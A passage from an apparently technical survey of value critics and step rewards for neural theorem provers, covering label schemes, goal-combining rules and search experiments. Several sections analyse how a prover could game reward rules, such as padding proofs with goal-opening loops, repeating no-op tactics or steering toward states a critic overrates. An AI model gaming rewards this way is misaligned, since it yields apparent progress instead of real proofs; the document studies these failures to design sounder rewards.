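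A rule that gives 1 for each closed goal and ignores opened ones gives 1 for every trip around a two-tactic loop that opens one goal and closes one, which adds up to 10 in an attempt of 20 tactics. A real proof that keeps a single goal open until the last tactic gets 1 for closing it, plus the outcome reward. If the rule also subtracts 1 for each opened goal, every trip adds up to zero. The reward is then a difference in potential, with the potential equal to minus the number of open goals, so the cancellation from reward-shaping theory applies. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues gave QEDCartographer's value equation a similar property, so that proving a goal never gains more than was lost by creating it.

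Published reward rules include some that lack this protection. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried a reward for each tactic equal to

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

Opening a second goal earns 0 under this formula, and closing it again earns 0.5. The system adds the reward only to proofs that succeed, so repeating this loop without finishing the proof earns nothing. But a prover could still pad a correct proof with such loops, which would raise both its total and its average reward. A ten-tactic proof that keeps one goal open until the end earns 1 in total, or 0.1 per tactic. With ten loops added, it would earn 6, or 0.2 per tactic. Training with this reward gave a slightly lower score on MiniF2F's test problems than training with rewards for success and failure alone (67.2% against 68.4%). The paper reports no padded proofs, and a gap that small could have other causes.

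*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) rewarded opening goals as well as closing them. Its prover for HOL4, another proof assistant, received 0.1 when a tactic produced new subgoals, 0.2 when it solved one, and −0.1 for anything else. Wu and colleagues subtracted 5 for each failed attempt, to discourage the agent from collecting rewards for "irrelevant progress". Before discounting, an agent that could alternate between opening and solving goals for all 50 steps allowed per attempt would collect 7.5, or 2.5 after the penalty.

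Proving a theorem earned a reward of 5, or 15 for a harder one, so success was still worth more than circling. But an agent with a chance p of proving a hard theorem would expect 15p − 5(1 − p) from trying, ignoring the small rewards along the way. That exceeds the 2.5 from circling only when p is above 0.375. Wu and colleagues point out that repeating one of their nine permitted tactics on the same goal eventually changes nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.1. This rules out the simplest loops, though not necessarily loops that combine several tactics. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues observe that each restriction on the tactics also reduces the number of theorems the system can prove.

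Penalizing opened goals stops the loop, but the count is still not a good measure of progress. In the proof of 2 ≤ 5, a prover that closes the left-hand goal with 4 as the middle number gets the same reward as one that uses 7, although only the first can still finish the proof. In the table at the start of this section, five of the six tactics leave the number of goals at one, so the rule gives them zero reward.

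### Learning only `exfalso` or only `simpl`

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues warn that a reward for simpler goals could teach an agent to run only `exfalso`. Similarly, they argue that a penalty for tactics that produce errors could teach it to repeatedly run tactics that can't fail, such as Coq's `simpl`.

They describe both outcomes as local minima, behaviours that no small change to the policy improves. Using `exfalso` earns the simplicity reward immediately. Most useful alternatives leave the statement about the same length or longer, and they earn a reward only if the agent finishes the proof. Early in training it rarely does, so it doesn't learn from experience that the alternatives are better.

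Even a small penalty for errors can make an agent better off not trying to prove the goal. Suppose each error subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a finished proof adds 1, and an attempt lasts 20 tactics. An agent whose tactics fail half the time loses about 1 per attempt, which cancels the reward for a finished proof. Unless it finishes almost every proof, it scores higher by repeating `simpl` for a total reward of 0.

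This depends on the proof assistant having tactics that succeed without doing anything. According to the Rocq manual, most tactics report an error when they don't apply, but a few, such as `auto`, succeed even if they leave the proof state unchanged. In Lean, `simp` fails when it finds nothing to simplify, but `intros` succeeds even when there is nothing to introduce, so an agent could exploit it. A system can prevent this by treating an unchanged state as an error, as TacticZero does with its −0.1 reward, but harmless tactics that swap the two sides of an equation back and forth would still be accepted.

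Sanchez-Stern and colleagues present both cases as things an agent might learn, not as experimental results. Both cases also concern hand-written rules. A learned critic has no explicit rule that shorter is better. It could have learned a similar rule from its training data, or it could have learned to check the hypotheses before trusting a False goal, and their argument is not enough to determine which.

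### Good steps that look worse

Surface features can also make a goal look harder than it is. Induction is the standard example, because it replaces one goal with two and makes the statements longer. In the n + 0 = n example, QEDCartographer's critic at first preferred `intros` for this reason or a similar one. Wu and colleagues give a HOL4 example in which a prover splits p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q into two goals and then uses induction on the truth value p, which leaves three goals open. They remark that a user might think the induction had made things worse. All three goals are trivial, although a single `simp` would have been quicker here.

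The size of the resulting penalty can be worked out for a reward that Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used to train a Lean prover. It grows smoothly with the number of goals a tactic removes:

reward = 2 · ln(1 + e^(d/2)), where d = goals before − goals after

A tactic that closes one goal earns 1.95, one that leaves the number of goals unchanged earns 1.39, and one that opens an extra goal earns 0.95. Invalid tactics earn 0. Training then compares each tactic with the others proposed for the same state. Suppose the policy proposes eight valid tactics, and seven leave the number of goals unchanged while the eighth, `induction`, opens an extra goal. The induction step has the lowest reward in the group, so training makes it less likely, even if it is the only one of the eight that leads to a proof.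 If four of the others were invalid, the group's average reward would fall to about 0.64, below the reward for induction, and training would make the same step more likely. Whether training encourages induction depends on how many errors the policy makes at that state. Rajaee and colleagues use induction as their example of a tactic that increases the number of goals.

An auxiliary lemma has a similar effect. To prove 2x ≤ x² + 1 for an integer x, one can first introduce the claim 0 ≤ (x − 1)². The state then contains two goals, and the original goal has an extra hypothesis. But the claim is an instance of a library lemma, and expanding the square and rearranging gives the inequality to be proved. Introducing the claim is the main idea of the proof, yet it increases both the number of goals and the length of the state.

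Rewarding new lemmas would correct this bias, but the prover could then earn reward by adding lemmas that don't help. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite finished Lean proofs, and one of their scores counts the separate subproofs in a proof. They had to add rules to exclude trivial subgoals and duplicate wrappers, and they acknowledge that the score still counts some questionable decompositions.

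Sometimes a proof gets easier when the prover sets out to prove more. Define a function on natural numbers by go(0, a) = a and go(n + 1, a) = go(n, a + 1), so that it moves n units from the first argument to the second. The goal is go(n, 0) = n. Direct induction gets stuck:

- go(n, 0) = n ⊢ go(n, 1) = n + 1

The induction hypothesis covers only the case where the second argument is 0, but the goal needs it for 1. The state is short, and its hypothesis looks almost like its conclusion. The goal has a proof because the theorem is true, but the hypothesis doesn't help find it, and a prover that keeps trying to use the hypothesis will get stuck.

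The remedy is to replace the goal before starting the induction. Lean's `suffices` lets the prover work on a different statement, provided that the original follows from it. Here the new statement is

- ⊢ ∀ a, go(n, a) = n + a

The generalized statement is longer, has an additional variable, and claims infinitely many equations when the prover needed only one. But its induction hypothesis holds for every a, including a + 1, so the inductive step takes one application of the hypothesis and some arithmetic. The `generalize` example also made a goal more general, by replacing the number 3 with a variable, but that change broke the proof. A critic has to distinguish these two cases, and it can't do so by the goal's length or number of variables.

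## How critics are trained and how well they predict

Lean reports when a proof is complete and when a tactic has failed, but not whether an open goal is provable or how far it is from a proof. The labels for training a critic therefore have to come from finished proofs, failed searches or human judges. A finished proof shows that every goal in it was provable, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a goal is unprovable. Which states a critic overrates depends largely on how its makers label states they have no proof for.

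### Labels from proofs and searches

The simplest label records whether a search proved the goal:

label(g) = 1 if the search proved g, and 0 otherwise

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used this label to train the critic for GPT-f, a language-model prover for the proof system Metamath, and repeatedly retrained the critic on goals from the prover's own searches. A goal one step from its proof and a goal forty steps away both get a label of 1.

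Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, replaced it with the length of the proof, sorted into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 holds the goals that the search did not prove, whose length counts as infinite. Bucket 1 holds proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 divide up the shorter ones, with 10 for the shortest. The critic gives each bucket b a probability p_b, and the score is the weighted average

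C = (1/10) · Σ b · p_b

(The paper writes the divisor as the number of buckets, which would be 11, but its own example gives a score of 1 to a goal that is certainly in bucket 10.) The average does not distinguish a long proof from an uncertain one. A critic gives a score of 0.5 both when it predicts with certainty that the proof takes about a dozen tactics and when it assigns equal probability to a very short proof and to no proof at all. This may be acceptable for ordering a search queue, but a policy rewarded with the score would get the same reward for a long, safe route as for a short, risky one.

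A third kind of label uses the search's own running estimates. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, describe a prover that grows many partial proofs of the same theorem. In each round, it picks one partial proof and has the critic score the goals still open in it. It then multiplies these scores back up to the theorem, and each tactic on the way keeps a running total W and a count of visits N. When the search ends, the labels are

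- 1 for a goal the search proved
- 0 for an "invalid" goal, where every tactic the policy proposed was rejected or led to another invalid goal
- W/N for any other goal with enough visits, taken from the tactic that the search prefers there

If the search tried a tactic four times and got values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the goal's label is their average, 0.3. Lample and colleagues call a critic trained on such labels "soft". For a "hard" critic, which follows GPT-f, the same goal would be labeled 0.

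QEDCartographer's critic learns a discounted length. Its training starts from human proofs, with the label γ^d for a goal that the human author proved in d tactics. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues then let the prover explore, and update the value V of a goal from the goals that each tactic leaves:

V(g) ← the largest value, over the proposed tactics, of γ · (product of V over the new goals)

When a tactic closes a goal, it leaves no new goals whose values need multiplying. The empty product is 1, so the closed goal gets the value γ, and the system needs no separate reward for closing it. If the prover finds a shorter proof than the human one, the shorter length becomes the label. The training set held 15,005 goals with human proofs of three to five tactics, because shorter proofs did not help and longer ones slowed training. For goals that need longer proofs, the critic has to extrapolate or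 build on its own earlier estimates.

The critic's estimates for n + 0 = n give a fair idea of its accuracy. After `induction n`, the proof eventually found needed three more tactics, and the critic estimated 5.0. After `reflexivity`, it needed two, and the critic estimated 3.0. After `simpl`, it needed one, and the critic estimated 2.9. A reward based on the change in the estimate would have been close to zero for `simpl`, even though that tactic brought the proof one step closer to completion.

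*LeanProgress* (George, Huang et al., 2025) uses a simple length label, the number of steps that remain. For the l-th state of a proof with n states, this is n − l.

### Comparisons and written judgements

A critic can also learn which of two states is better without any absolute number. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, build two kinds of pairs from each successful Lean search. In a path pair, both states lie on the finished proof, and the later one should score higher. In a sibling pair, both states come from the same parent by different tactics, and the one on the finished proof should score higher than the one that led nowhere. The usual loss for such training is

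−log σ(V(better) − V(worse))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A proof path of length ten gives up to 45 path pairs, so a modest number of proofs yields a lot of data.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, and the scores have no natural zero. Using the raw scores as step rewards would therefore add an arbitrary bonus or penalty for every extra step.

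A more serious gap is that no training pair compares a dead end with the state before it. For example, a proof may pass through s₈ and then s₉, while a bad tactic takes the prover from s₈ to a false sibling of s₉. The pairs rank s₉ above both s₈ and the false sibling, but they don't rank those two against each other. A critic can therefore satisfy every training comparison and still score the false sibling above s₈. A policy rewarded for increases in score would then be rewarded for the bad tactic, though less than for the good one. It is unknown whether the critic of InternLM2.5-StepProver does this. Wu and colleagues justify sibling pairs by arguing that a proof can always go from the sibling to the good state and on to the end. This is true of harmless detours such as `symmetry`, but not of a tactic like `exfalso`, which cannot be undone.

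*Compile to Compress* (2026) applies the same kind of training to whole proofs under repair. Its value model compares drafts instead of tactic states, so it can't score single tactics.

Human judges supply the labels in the remaining approach. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Leibniz, which reads a Lean tactic state together with an informal proposal for how to continue. It writes a critique and then gives marks from 1 to 5 for logic, for fit with the tactic state and for clarity. A written mark has to be a whole number, so the system reads the score from the probabilities that the model gives to the five digits:

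score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + 3 · P(3) + 4 · P(4) + 5 · P(5)

If the critic assigns 40% probability to 3 and 60% to 4, the score is 3.6. The training loss is the sum of the usual text-prediction loss and half the mean squared difference between these scores and expert annotators' fractional marks.

The data set is small, with about 1,800 records for training and 400 for testing. Given one correct and one flawed proposal for the same tactic state, Leibniz ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. A version with a conventional numerical output reached 81.2%, and GPT-4o without special training reached 72.4%. If the test consisted of 400 pairs, each figure would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so Leibniz's lead over the conventional version may be due to chance, though it certainly did better than guessing.

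Unlike most of the other training sets, this one deliberately includes bad examples. Many are fluent mathematics that doesn't prove the goal, such as an appeal to the Pythagorean theorem for the goal 0 < n · n. But people and programs produced these flaws in advance, whereas training would push a policy toward flaws that this particular model misses. Ji and colleagues did not use the scores in a search or as a reward, and name reinforcement learning as future work. They also found that sampling a different critique could change the marks after it, so they always use the model's most likely text.

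### Several open goals

Most tactic states with more than one goal need a rule for combining the goals' scores. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues multiply the scores. For the two goals after `induction n`, this gave 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. Multiplying powers of γ adds their exponents, so multiplying the scores amounts to adding up the steps that the goals need.

Multiplying the scores also removes the incentive to create trivial goals, because no score is above 1 and so an extra goal can't raise the product. Suppose the prover has only the goal that scores 0.59, and it introduces an extra claim such as 0 = 0, which takes one step to prove and scores 0.9. The state's score drops to 0.53, then returns to 0.59 once the claim is proved. If the rule added the scores instead, opening the trivial goal would raise the state's score from 0.59 to 1.49.

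This protection works only if the reward is the change in score. A prover rewarded with the raw score after each tactic would still receive 0.53 and then 0.59 for the detour. The protection also depends on the critic scoring each goal accurately. Suppose the critic scores 0 ≤ a · b at 0.73, then gives 0.9 to each of the two false goals left by `apply mul_nonneg` because they look easy. The state's score, which is the product of the two, rises to 0.81 even though the proof can no longer be completed from that state.

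Lample and colleagues also multiply goal scores, but their scores are probabilities, and the product is correct only if the goals succeed or fail independently, an assumption they make for simplicity. The goals 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b from the same misused lemma tend to be true or false together. If each has a 50% chance and they always agree, the chance of proving both is 50%, but the product is 25%. The product therefore underrates the state here, which is safer than overrating it.

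AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so a state with two goals that are each three steps away counts as three, while a state with goals one and five steps away counts as five. Summing the distances would give six in both cases. The longest-branch rule is more vulnerable than a sum to a false goal that looks easy. If a state has a true goal five steps away and a false goal with an estimated distance of one, it scores the same as it would without the false goal.

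The same issue comes up when a search chooses which subgoal to work on. *Aristotle* (2025) treats proving as a game in which the prover picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting states, so that failures on hard goals show up early. But Lample and colleagues object to following only the hardest goal, because the search can miss a goal that looks easy but is impossible. Their own search works on all the goals of a partial proof at once.

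Some critics, including those of Polu and colleagues and George and colleagues, give the whole tactic state one score, so they need no rule for combining the scores of separate goals. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that a state can contain arbitrarily many goals, and that scoring each one separately makes the critic's task easier. However, goals that share an undetermined value, such as 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, can't be scored separately, and Lample and colleagues split a state only where its goals are independent.

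### Failed searches as labels

The approaches differ most in what they do with a state for which nobody has found a proof.

| Critic | Label on a finished proof | Label without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Polu and Sutskever | 1 | 0 |
| Polu and colleagues | bucket 1 to 10, by length | bucket 0 |
| Lample and colleagues, soft | 1 | 0 if every tactic fails, otherwise the search's average |
| Sanchez-Stern and colleagues | γ^d | 0 if every tactic gives an error, otherwise updated from later goals |
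| George and colleagues | steps remaining | none (not in the data) |
| Wu and colleagues | above earlier states | below the sibling on the finished proof |
| Ji and colleagues | annotators' marks | annotators' marks |

Labelling every unproved goal as a failure produces many wrong labels. Polu and colleagues take their negative examples from successful searches, using goals that the prover visited but had not proved when the search ended. They acknowledge that some of these goals may be provable but had low priority. Under their rule, the state after `intros` in the n + 0 = n example would go into bucket 0, which represents infinite proof length, even though the goal is a true theorem. Combining searches from several rounds corrects some of these labels, because a goal leaves bucket 0 once any search proves it.

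Lample and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to label every unfinished goal zero. In one of their three environments, a prover whose critic was trained on these hard labels did worse than one with no critic. The incorrect zeros fall on goals that the current policy rarely explores, so the critic learns the policy's biases. Using such a critic as a reward would make the policy less likely to try new routes, which is a different problem from overrating dead ends.

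An "invalid" label is more selective, but it depends on the prover that ran the search. Suppose one in twenty tactics sampled from the policy would make progress on a provable goal, and Lean rejects the rest. Eight samples then miss the good tactic 66% of the time, and the goal gets a 0. QEDCartographer has a similar rule for goals where every proposed tactic produces an error. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues say that a prover built on the same tactic predictor can never prove such goals, so the label is correct for that prover. If training later changes the policy, the label is out of date.

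However, the rule often fails to mark unprovable goals as dead ends. It requires every tactic to fail, and on most false goals some harmless tactic still runs, such as `symmetry` on a false equation. The state after `intros` is again an example, because all three tactics proposed there run.

The update rule determines what happens to the values of such goals. Every tactic applied to an unprovable goal leaves at least one unprovable goal, since otherwise the original goal would be provable. Under QEDCartographer's rule, the new value of an unprovable goal is therefore at most γ times the highest value of any unprovable goal. If all of them start at 0.8 and γ is 0.9, twenty rounds of updates bring them below 0.1. The soft labels of Lample and colleagues have no such discount. If the critic scores a family of unprovable goals at 0.8 and the search moves only among them, the average it returns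 is also 0.8, and training reinforces the critic's error until the search has exhausted every way forward. QEDCartographer's discount is an advantage, but the calculation assumes that every goal has a separate value and is updated regularly, whereas a neural network is trained on only some of these goals and generalises to the rest.

### A predictor trained only on finished proofs

George and colleagues avoid faulty negatives by training without negatives. They ran an existing prover, ReProver, on theorems from Mathlib and from Lean Workbook Plus, a large collection of problems translated into Lean. When it found several proofs of a theorem, they kept the shortest. They used each state in that proof as a training example, labelled with the number of steps remaining.

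Most of the proofs were very short, averaging 2.47 steps, so a predictor trained on them could do well by always predicting one or two steps. George and colleagues therefore kept only 1% of the data from proofs of one to five steps, 30% from those of six to ten, 50% and 70% from the next two ranges, and all of it from proofs of 21 steps or more. This raised the average length to 10.1 steps and left about 80,000 proof trajectories. They put all states from the same theorem in the same split, so the model was tested on theorems it had not seen in training.

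The two critics are fine-tuned versions of a code model with 1.3 billion parameters. One reads only the current tactic state, and the other also reads the tactics used so far. A prediction counts as accurate only if it gives the exact number of steps.

| Length of proof | Test states | Accuracy, state only | Accuracy, with history | Mean error in steps, state only | Mean error in steps, with history |
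|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,820 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 1,170 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 567 | 49.2% | 69.8% | 6.95 | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 563 | 61.8% | 75.4% | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| 21 or more | 3,700 | 61.1% | 78.2% | 8.45 | 5.05 |
| All | 8,820 | 62.5% | 75.8% | 5.08 | 3.15 |

Predicting the exact number of remaining steps three times out of four is impressive. The mean error of 3.15 steps is harder to interpret because it includes the exact predictions, which have zero error. Since 24.2% of the predictions are wrong, a wrong prediction misses by about 13 steps on average. The direction of these misses matters a great deal for a reward, because underestimating the distance means overrating the state, but the published figures are absolute errors and don't show the direction.

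Including the tactic history improves predictions in every range. George and colleagues suggest that the history shows which technique or strategy the proof is following. However, two routes to the same tactic state can then get different scores. If a critic that uses the history supplied the reward, the reward would depend partly on text the prover writes, so a policy might raise its score by changing its proof style without changing the goals.

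In a search on Mathlib theorems, George and colleagues ranked states by a mixture of the predicted steps and the policy's log probabilities:

ranking score = α · (−2 · predicted steps / maximum steps) + (1 − α) · log probability

With α = 0, the search used log probabilities alone and proved 41.4% of the test theorems. With α = 0.2, it also used the predictor and proved 45.2%, a gain of 3.8 percentage points, and the result varied by about 0.6 points between runs. A stronger base model raised the accuracy of the predictions to 79.4% and the proof rate to 46.4%. But with α = 1, where only the predicted steps count, the search proved 18.5%.

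This drop is surprising because the predictor is exact three times out of four. One plausible reason is that the search soon reaches states unlike those on which the accuracy was measured. It samples 32 tactics per state, and most of the resulting states don't lie on any proof that ReProver found. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and another possible cause is that whole-number predictions leave many ties in the queue. Still, the log probabilities evidently limit the effect of the predictor's mistakes, and a step reward based only on predicted progress would lack that safeguard. George and colleagues propose using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning but have not tried it.

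This predictor is trained only on goals from finished proofs, so its training data contains no unprovable goals. It can only output a finite number of steps, even for a false goal. In effect, it estimates how long a proof would be if one existed. A sensible estimate for the false goal 3 · 3 = 16 is one step, the same as for the true goal 4 · 4 = 16. A critic with a separate category for unproved goals can at least represent the difference.

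George and colleagues include a screenshot of this happening among their examples of successful predictions. The displayed goal ends in an internal placeholder where the equation to be proved should be, so Lean had evidently failed to read part of the theorem. No ordinary proof can close such a goal, but the predictor estimated that one step remained.

Jain and colleagues found that overly favourable estimates can misdirect a search even when no policy is learning. One version of their LEVER system looks for proofs that cite as few results as possible from outside the theorem's own subject. They first scored every open goal at 0 such citations, the lowest possible number. Every unexplored goal then looked perfect, so the search kept drawing new decompositions instead of working on those it had, and its graphs grew huge. They replaced this unstable version with one that used a constant estimate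 of 4, a fairly low value among solved goals.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Testing on new theorems shows that a predictor has not merely memorised its training proofs. In the LeanProgress test, however, the new states, like the training states, all lie on proofs that ReProver completed. Two predictors could score identically on these 8,820 states even if one gave false goals enormous distances and the other gave them a distance of one, and the two would have very different effects as step rewards.

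Held-out accuracy also weights states by how often they occur in the test set, whereas training shifts a policy toward the states with the highest rewards. Suppose a critic badly overrates only 5% of the states that a prover can reach in one tactic. A policy that picks a tactic at random reaches one of them 5% of the time. If the prover samples eight tactics and the errors are independent, at least one tactic leads to an overrated state 34% of the time, and with 32 tactics this rises to 81%. If the overrated states also get the highest scores, a prover that selects by score will choose one that often. The 5% figure also stops being accurate as training changes the policy.

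There is already some sign that critics lose value away from their training data, even without a policy that exploits them. Polu and colleagues trained theirs on searches for Mathlib proofs, and report that the benefit carried over only to a limited extent to competition problems. (The model had also learned from new proof steps by then, so the critic may not be the only cause.)

A more direct test of the central question would take states from a policy trained on the critic's score and compare their scores with the results of long searches. It would also report how often the highest-scoring states are unprovable, which would require goals that have been refuted. The critics described here were all published without this figure. The closest test is the ranking test by Ji and colleagues, which includes flawed proposals, but those proposals had not been optimised against the critic. Wu and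 colleagues list the lack of a stable metric for critics as a limitation of their work, and say that it makes a critic hard to improve from one round to the next.

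## Search experiments in which the critic only ranks states

Critics have no agreed metric of their own, so most papers evaluate them by running the prover with and without the critic and counting the theorems it proves. The baseline usually ranks states by the probabilities the policy assigned to its tactics, rather than at random, so the comparison measures what the critic adds to the policy's confidence. A clean experiment changes only the score used to rank states and keeps the policy, search algorithm and budget fixed.

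Polu and Sutskever cited repeated training of a critic as one reason GPT-f worked. Later results are more mixed, and few come from well-controlled experiments.

### Changing only the score

*HUNYUANPROVER* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the cleanest comparisons, using a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters. It compares two ways of ranking states in best-first search on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F. One uses the policy's confidence in the latest tactic, and the other uses a critic that predicts the number of steps remaining. This distance critic first predicts whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the range, then keeps halving the chosen part until it reaches an exact value.

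They also trained a critic to predict whether a state leads to a proof at all. They used it only with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a state several times and weighs the state's score against the number of earlier visits.

| Policy version | Best-first, policy's confidence | Best-first, distance critic | Monte Carlo tree search, success critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| v12 | 61.07% | – | 62.29% |
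| v14 | 62.70% | 65.57% | 66.39% |
| v16 | 64.75% | 68.44% | – |

With the distance critic, the prover solved seven more problems under version 14 of the policy and nine more under version 16. Version 16 had 600 attempts per problem, so a few more attempts without the distance critic would not have solved the extra problems. The last column can't show which critic is better, because the search algorithm changes along with the critic.

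Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran a similar test of QEDCartographer's critic on CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs. With the same tactic predictor, best-first search proved 22% more theorems when it ranked states by the critic than when it ranked them by the product of the tactic probabilities. That gain is probably fewer than 20 theorems, since QEDCartographer's default search proves 103 of the 507 theorems in the test set.

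The two searches together proved 34% more theorems than the search by probabilities alone. So for every 100 theorems that the search by probabilities, a much simpler ranking, proved, the search by critic proved 122 but missed 12 of the original 100.

Part of the critic's advantage on CompCert may come from a weakness of the baseline. A product of probabilities can only fall as a proof gets longer. After ten tactics with a probability of 60% each, the product is 0.006, so the search would rather try an opening tactic that the policy considered 1% likely. A critic that scores the state instead of the route has no such bias. (HunyuanProver's baseline doesn't have it either, because it looks only at the latest tactic.)

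A prover can also correct the bias without a critic. *BFS-Prover* (2025) adjusts the policy's score for length so that best-first search explores deeper proofs, and also trains the policy to avoid tactics that produce errors. It solved 72.95% of MiniF2F's test problems. HunyuanProver's best result with a critic was lower, but the two systems have different policies and budgets. The comparison therefore shows only that a strong result at the time did not require a critic.

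### Comparisons that change more than the score

Polu and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their first model ranked states by probability and proved 46.7% of held-out Mathlib theorems in a single search of up to 512 expansions, with eight tactics per expansion. Their second model ranked states with a critic and proved 56.3%. But the second model had also learned new tactics from proofs the first model had found. They did not run the second model with probability ranking, so the critic's share of the 9.6-point gain is unknown.

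The comparison of two kinds of critic is better controlled, because both versions learned from the same new tactics. The type of label made little difference here. Search with a critic trained on proof length proved 56.3% of theorems, and search with one trained only on success or failure proved 55.6%. With eight attempts per theorem, the figures were 66.3% and 65.9%.

On MiniF2F's validation problems, the critic and the new tactics together raised the success rate only from 28.4% to 28.5%. With eight attempts it rose from 33.6% to 35.5%.

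In HyperTree Proof Search, Lample and colleagues continuously trained the policy and the critic on the results of their own searches, so removing the critic also changes the proofs from which the policy learns. In the run without a critic, they gave every open goal a constant score of 0.5. The search multiplies the scores of the open goals, so a partial proof with one open goal gets 0.5, one with two gets 0.25 and one with three gets 0.125. The baseline therefore still prefers partial proofs with few open goals.

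| Theorems | No critic | Hard critic | Soft critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 64.8% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| Metamath, test | 52.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Equations | 65.6% | 63.1% | 78.1% |

The hard critic learned to score every unfinished goal at 0, while the soft critic learned the search's own estimates for those goals. In Equations, an environment for proving identities such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x), the prover proved 125 of 160 identities at least once during training with the soft critic, 105 without a critic and 101 with the hard critic. For the Metamath figures, the prover had eight attempts at each theorem.

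Search with the hard critic proved only four fewer identities than search with no critic, which could be chance. It proved 24 fewer than search with the soft critic, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On Metamath's test theorems, the two critics did equally well. The hard critic plausibly did worse only on Equations because the policy there started from randomly generated theorems, which are much simpler than the identities. Without training on the identities, that policy never proved more than 36% of them. Such a weak policy fails to prove many provable goals, and hard labels mark all of them as failures.

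QEDCartographer's headline result compares two systems that differ in their search algorithm as well as in the use of a critic. Proverbot9001 searches depth-first, whereas QEDCartographer uses A* search, which ranks a state by the number of steps already taken plus the critic's estimate of the steps remaining. On CoqGym, a benchmark drawn from open-source Coq projects, QEDCartographer proved 2,445 theorems, 8% more than the 2,259 that Proverbot9001 proved with the same limit of 512 search steps (the paper gives 11%). Even without the limit, Proverbot9001 proved only 2,400.

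When QEDCartographer used the same critic in a plain best-first search, it proved 2,297 theorems, 148 fewer than with A* search and 38 more than Proverbot9001. Most of its lead over Proverbot9001 therefore depends on combining the critic's estimates with the length of the proof so far. The tactic probabilities can't replace the critic in A* search because they don't convert into a number of steps, so no version of this experiment isolates the critic. At the same limit, Proverbot9001 proved 87 theorems that QEDCartographer missed.

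For InternLM2.5-StepProver, Wu and colleagues kept the policy fixed but never ran the critic alone. They compared using best-first search in every pass with using it in half the passes and following the critic in the other half. Each pass was one search of up to 600 expansions, with 32 tactics per expansion.

| Passes | Test, best-first only | Test, mixture | Validation, best-first only | Validation, mixture |
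|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 69.6% |

In a later abstract, Wu and colleagues credit the critic with the whole rise from 59.4% to 65.9%, or about 16 of MiniF2F's test problems. The extra proofs almost certainly come from the critic-guided half. Going from 64 to 256 best-first passes adds only 0.2 points on the test problems, so giving up half of those passes loses almost no proofs.

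This doesn't show that the critic ranks states better than the policy's probabilities do. Repeated runs of one search method tend to solve the same problems, and a second method that orders states differently will usually solve some new ones, even if it solves fewer on its own. Two further runs would have helped settle the question, one with the critic in every pass and one that mixed best-first search with some other ordering.

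Wu and colleagues also stress that the critic leads to longer proofs, averaging 4.44 steps against 1.66 for best-first search. This is useful when a theorem has no short proof, but HunyuanProver with its distance critic took more steps than necessary on some of the easiest theorems. QEDCartographer, whose A* search counts the steps already taken, found shorter proofs than Proverbot9001 on the theorems that both proved, averaging 5.86 tactics against 7.87. Proof length seems to depend more on how the search uses the critic than on the critic.

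### More accurate critics, few extra proofs

*DT-Solver* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the critic's accuracy limits how many theorems a search proves by comparing five critics of increasing accuracy on Mathlib. The critics learned from recorded searches to predict whether a path would lead to a proof, and most differed in how much of the path they received as input. The policy, search algorithm and number of tactics per expansion stayed the same.

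| Score used in the search | Accuracy of the critic | Theorems proved | Expansions on the right path, successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probabilities, no critic | – | 47.9% | 51.7% |
| Critic in the style of GPT-f | 63.6% | 47.6% | 48.1% |
| Critic reads the current state | 66.4% | 48.2% | 47.6% |
| Critic reads the first and current states | 68.0% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| Critic reads the previous and current states | 69.4% | 49.6% | 44.5% |
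| Critic reads the whole path | 70.7% | 48.4% | 45.5% |

The critics' accuracy rises by seven points from the weakest to the strongest, but the share of theorems proved varies by no more than two points. Search without a critic proves a share within the same range. It also spent the largest share of its expansions on the right path in successful searches. That comparison is not entirely fair, since a method that also solves harder theorems will take more wrong turns on them.

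The search algorithm made a far larger difference than the critic. Ordinary best-first search tries only one set of tactics per state, so it can run out of states long before the time limit if those tactics don't lead to a proof. DT-Solver can return to a state and sample more tactics from the policy. With eight tactics per expansion, ordinary best-first search proved 39.9% of the theorems. DT-Solver's search proved 47.9% without a critic and 48.4% with a critic that takes the whole path as input, so the critic accounts for half a point of the 8.5-point gain.

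Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because the policy often fails to propose a useful tactic even when the search has picked the right state, and because the critics may not yet be accurate enough to help much. One practical reason the most accurate critic didn't prove the most theorems is that the whole path was too long for its input in 53% of cases. In those cases, the system cut off the beginning of the path, including the theorem.

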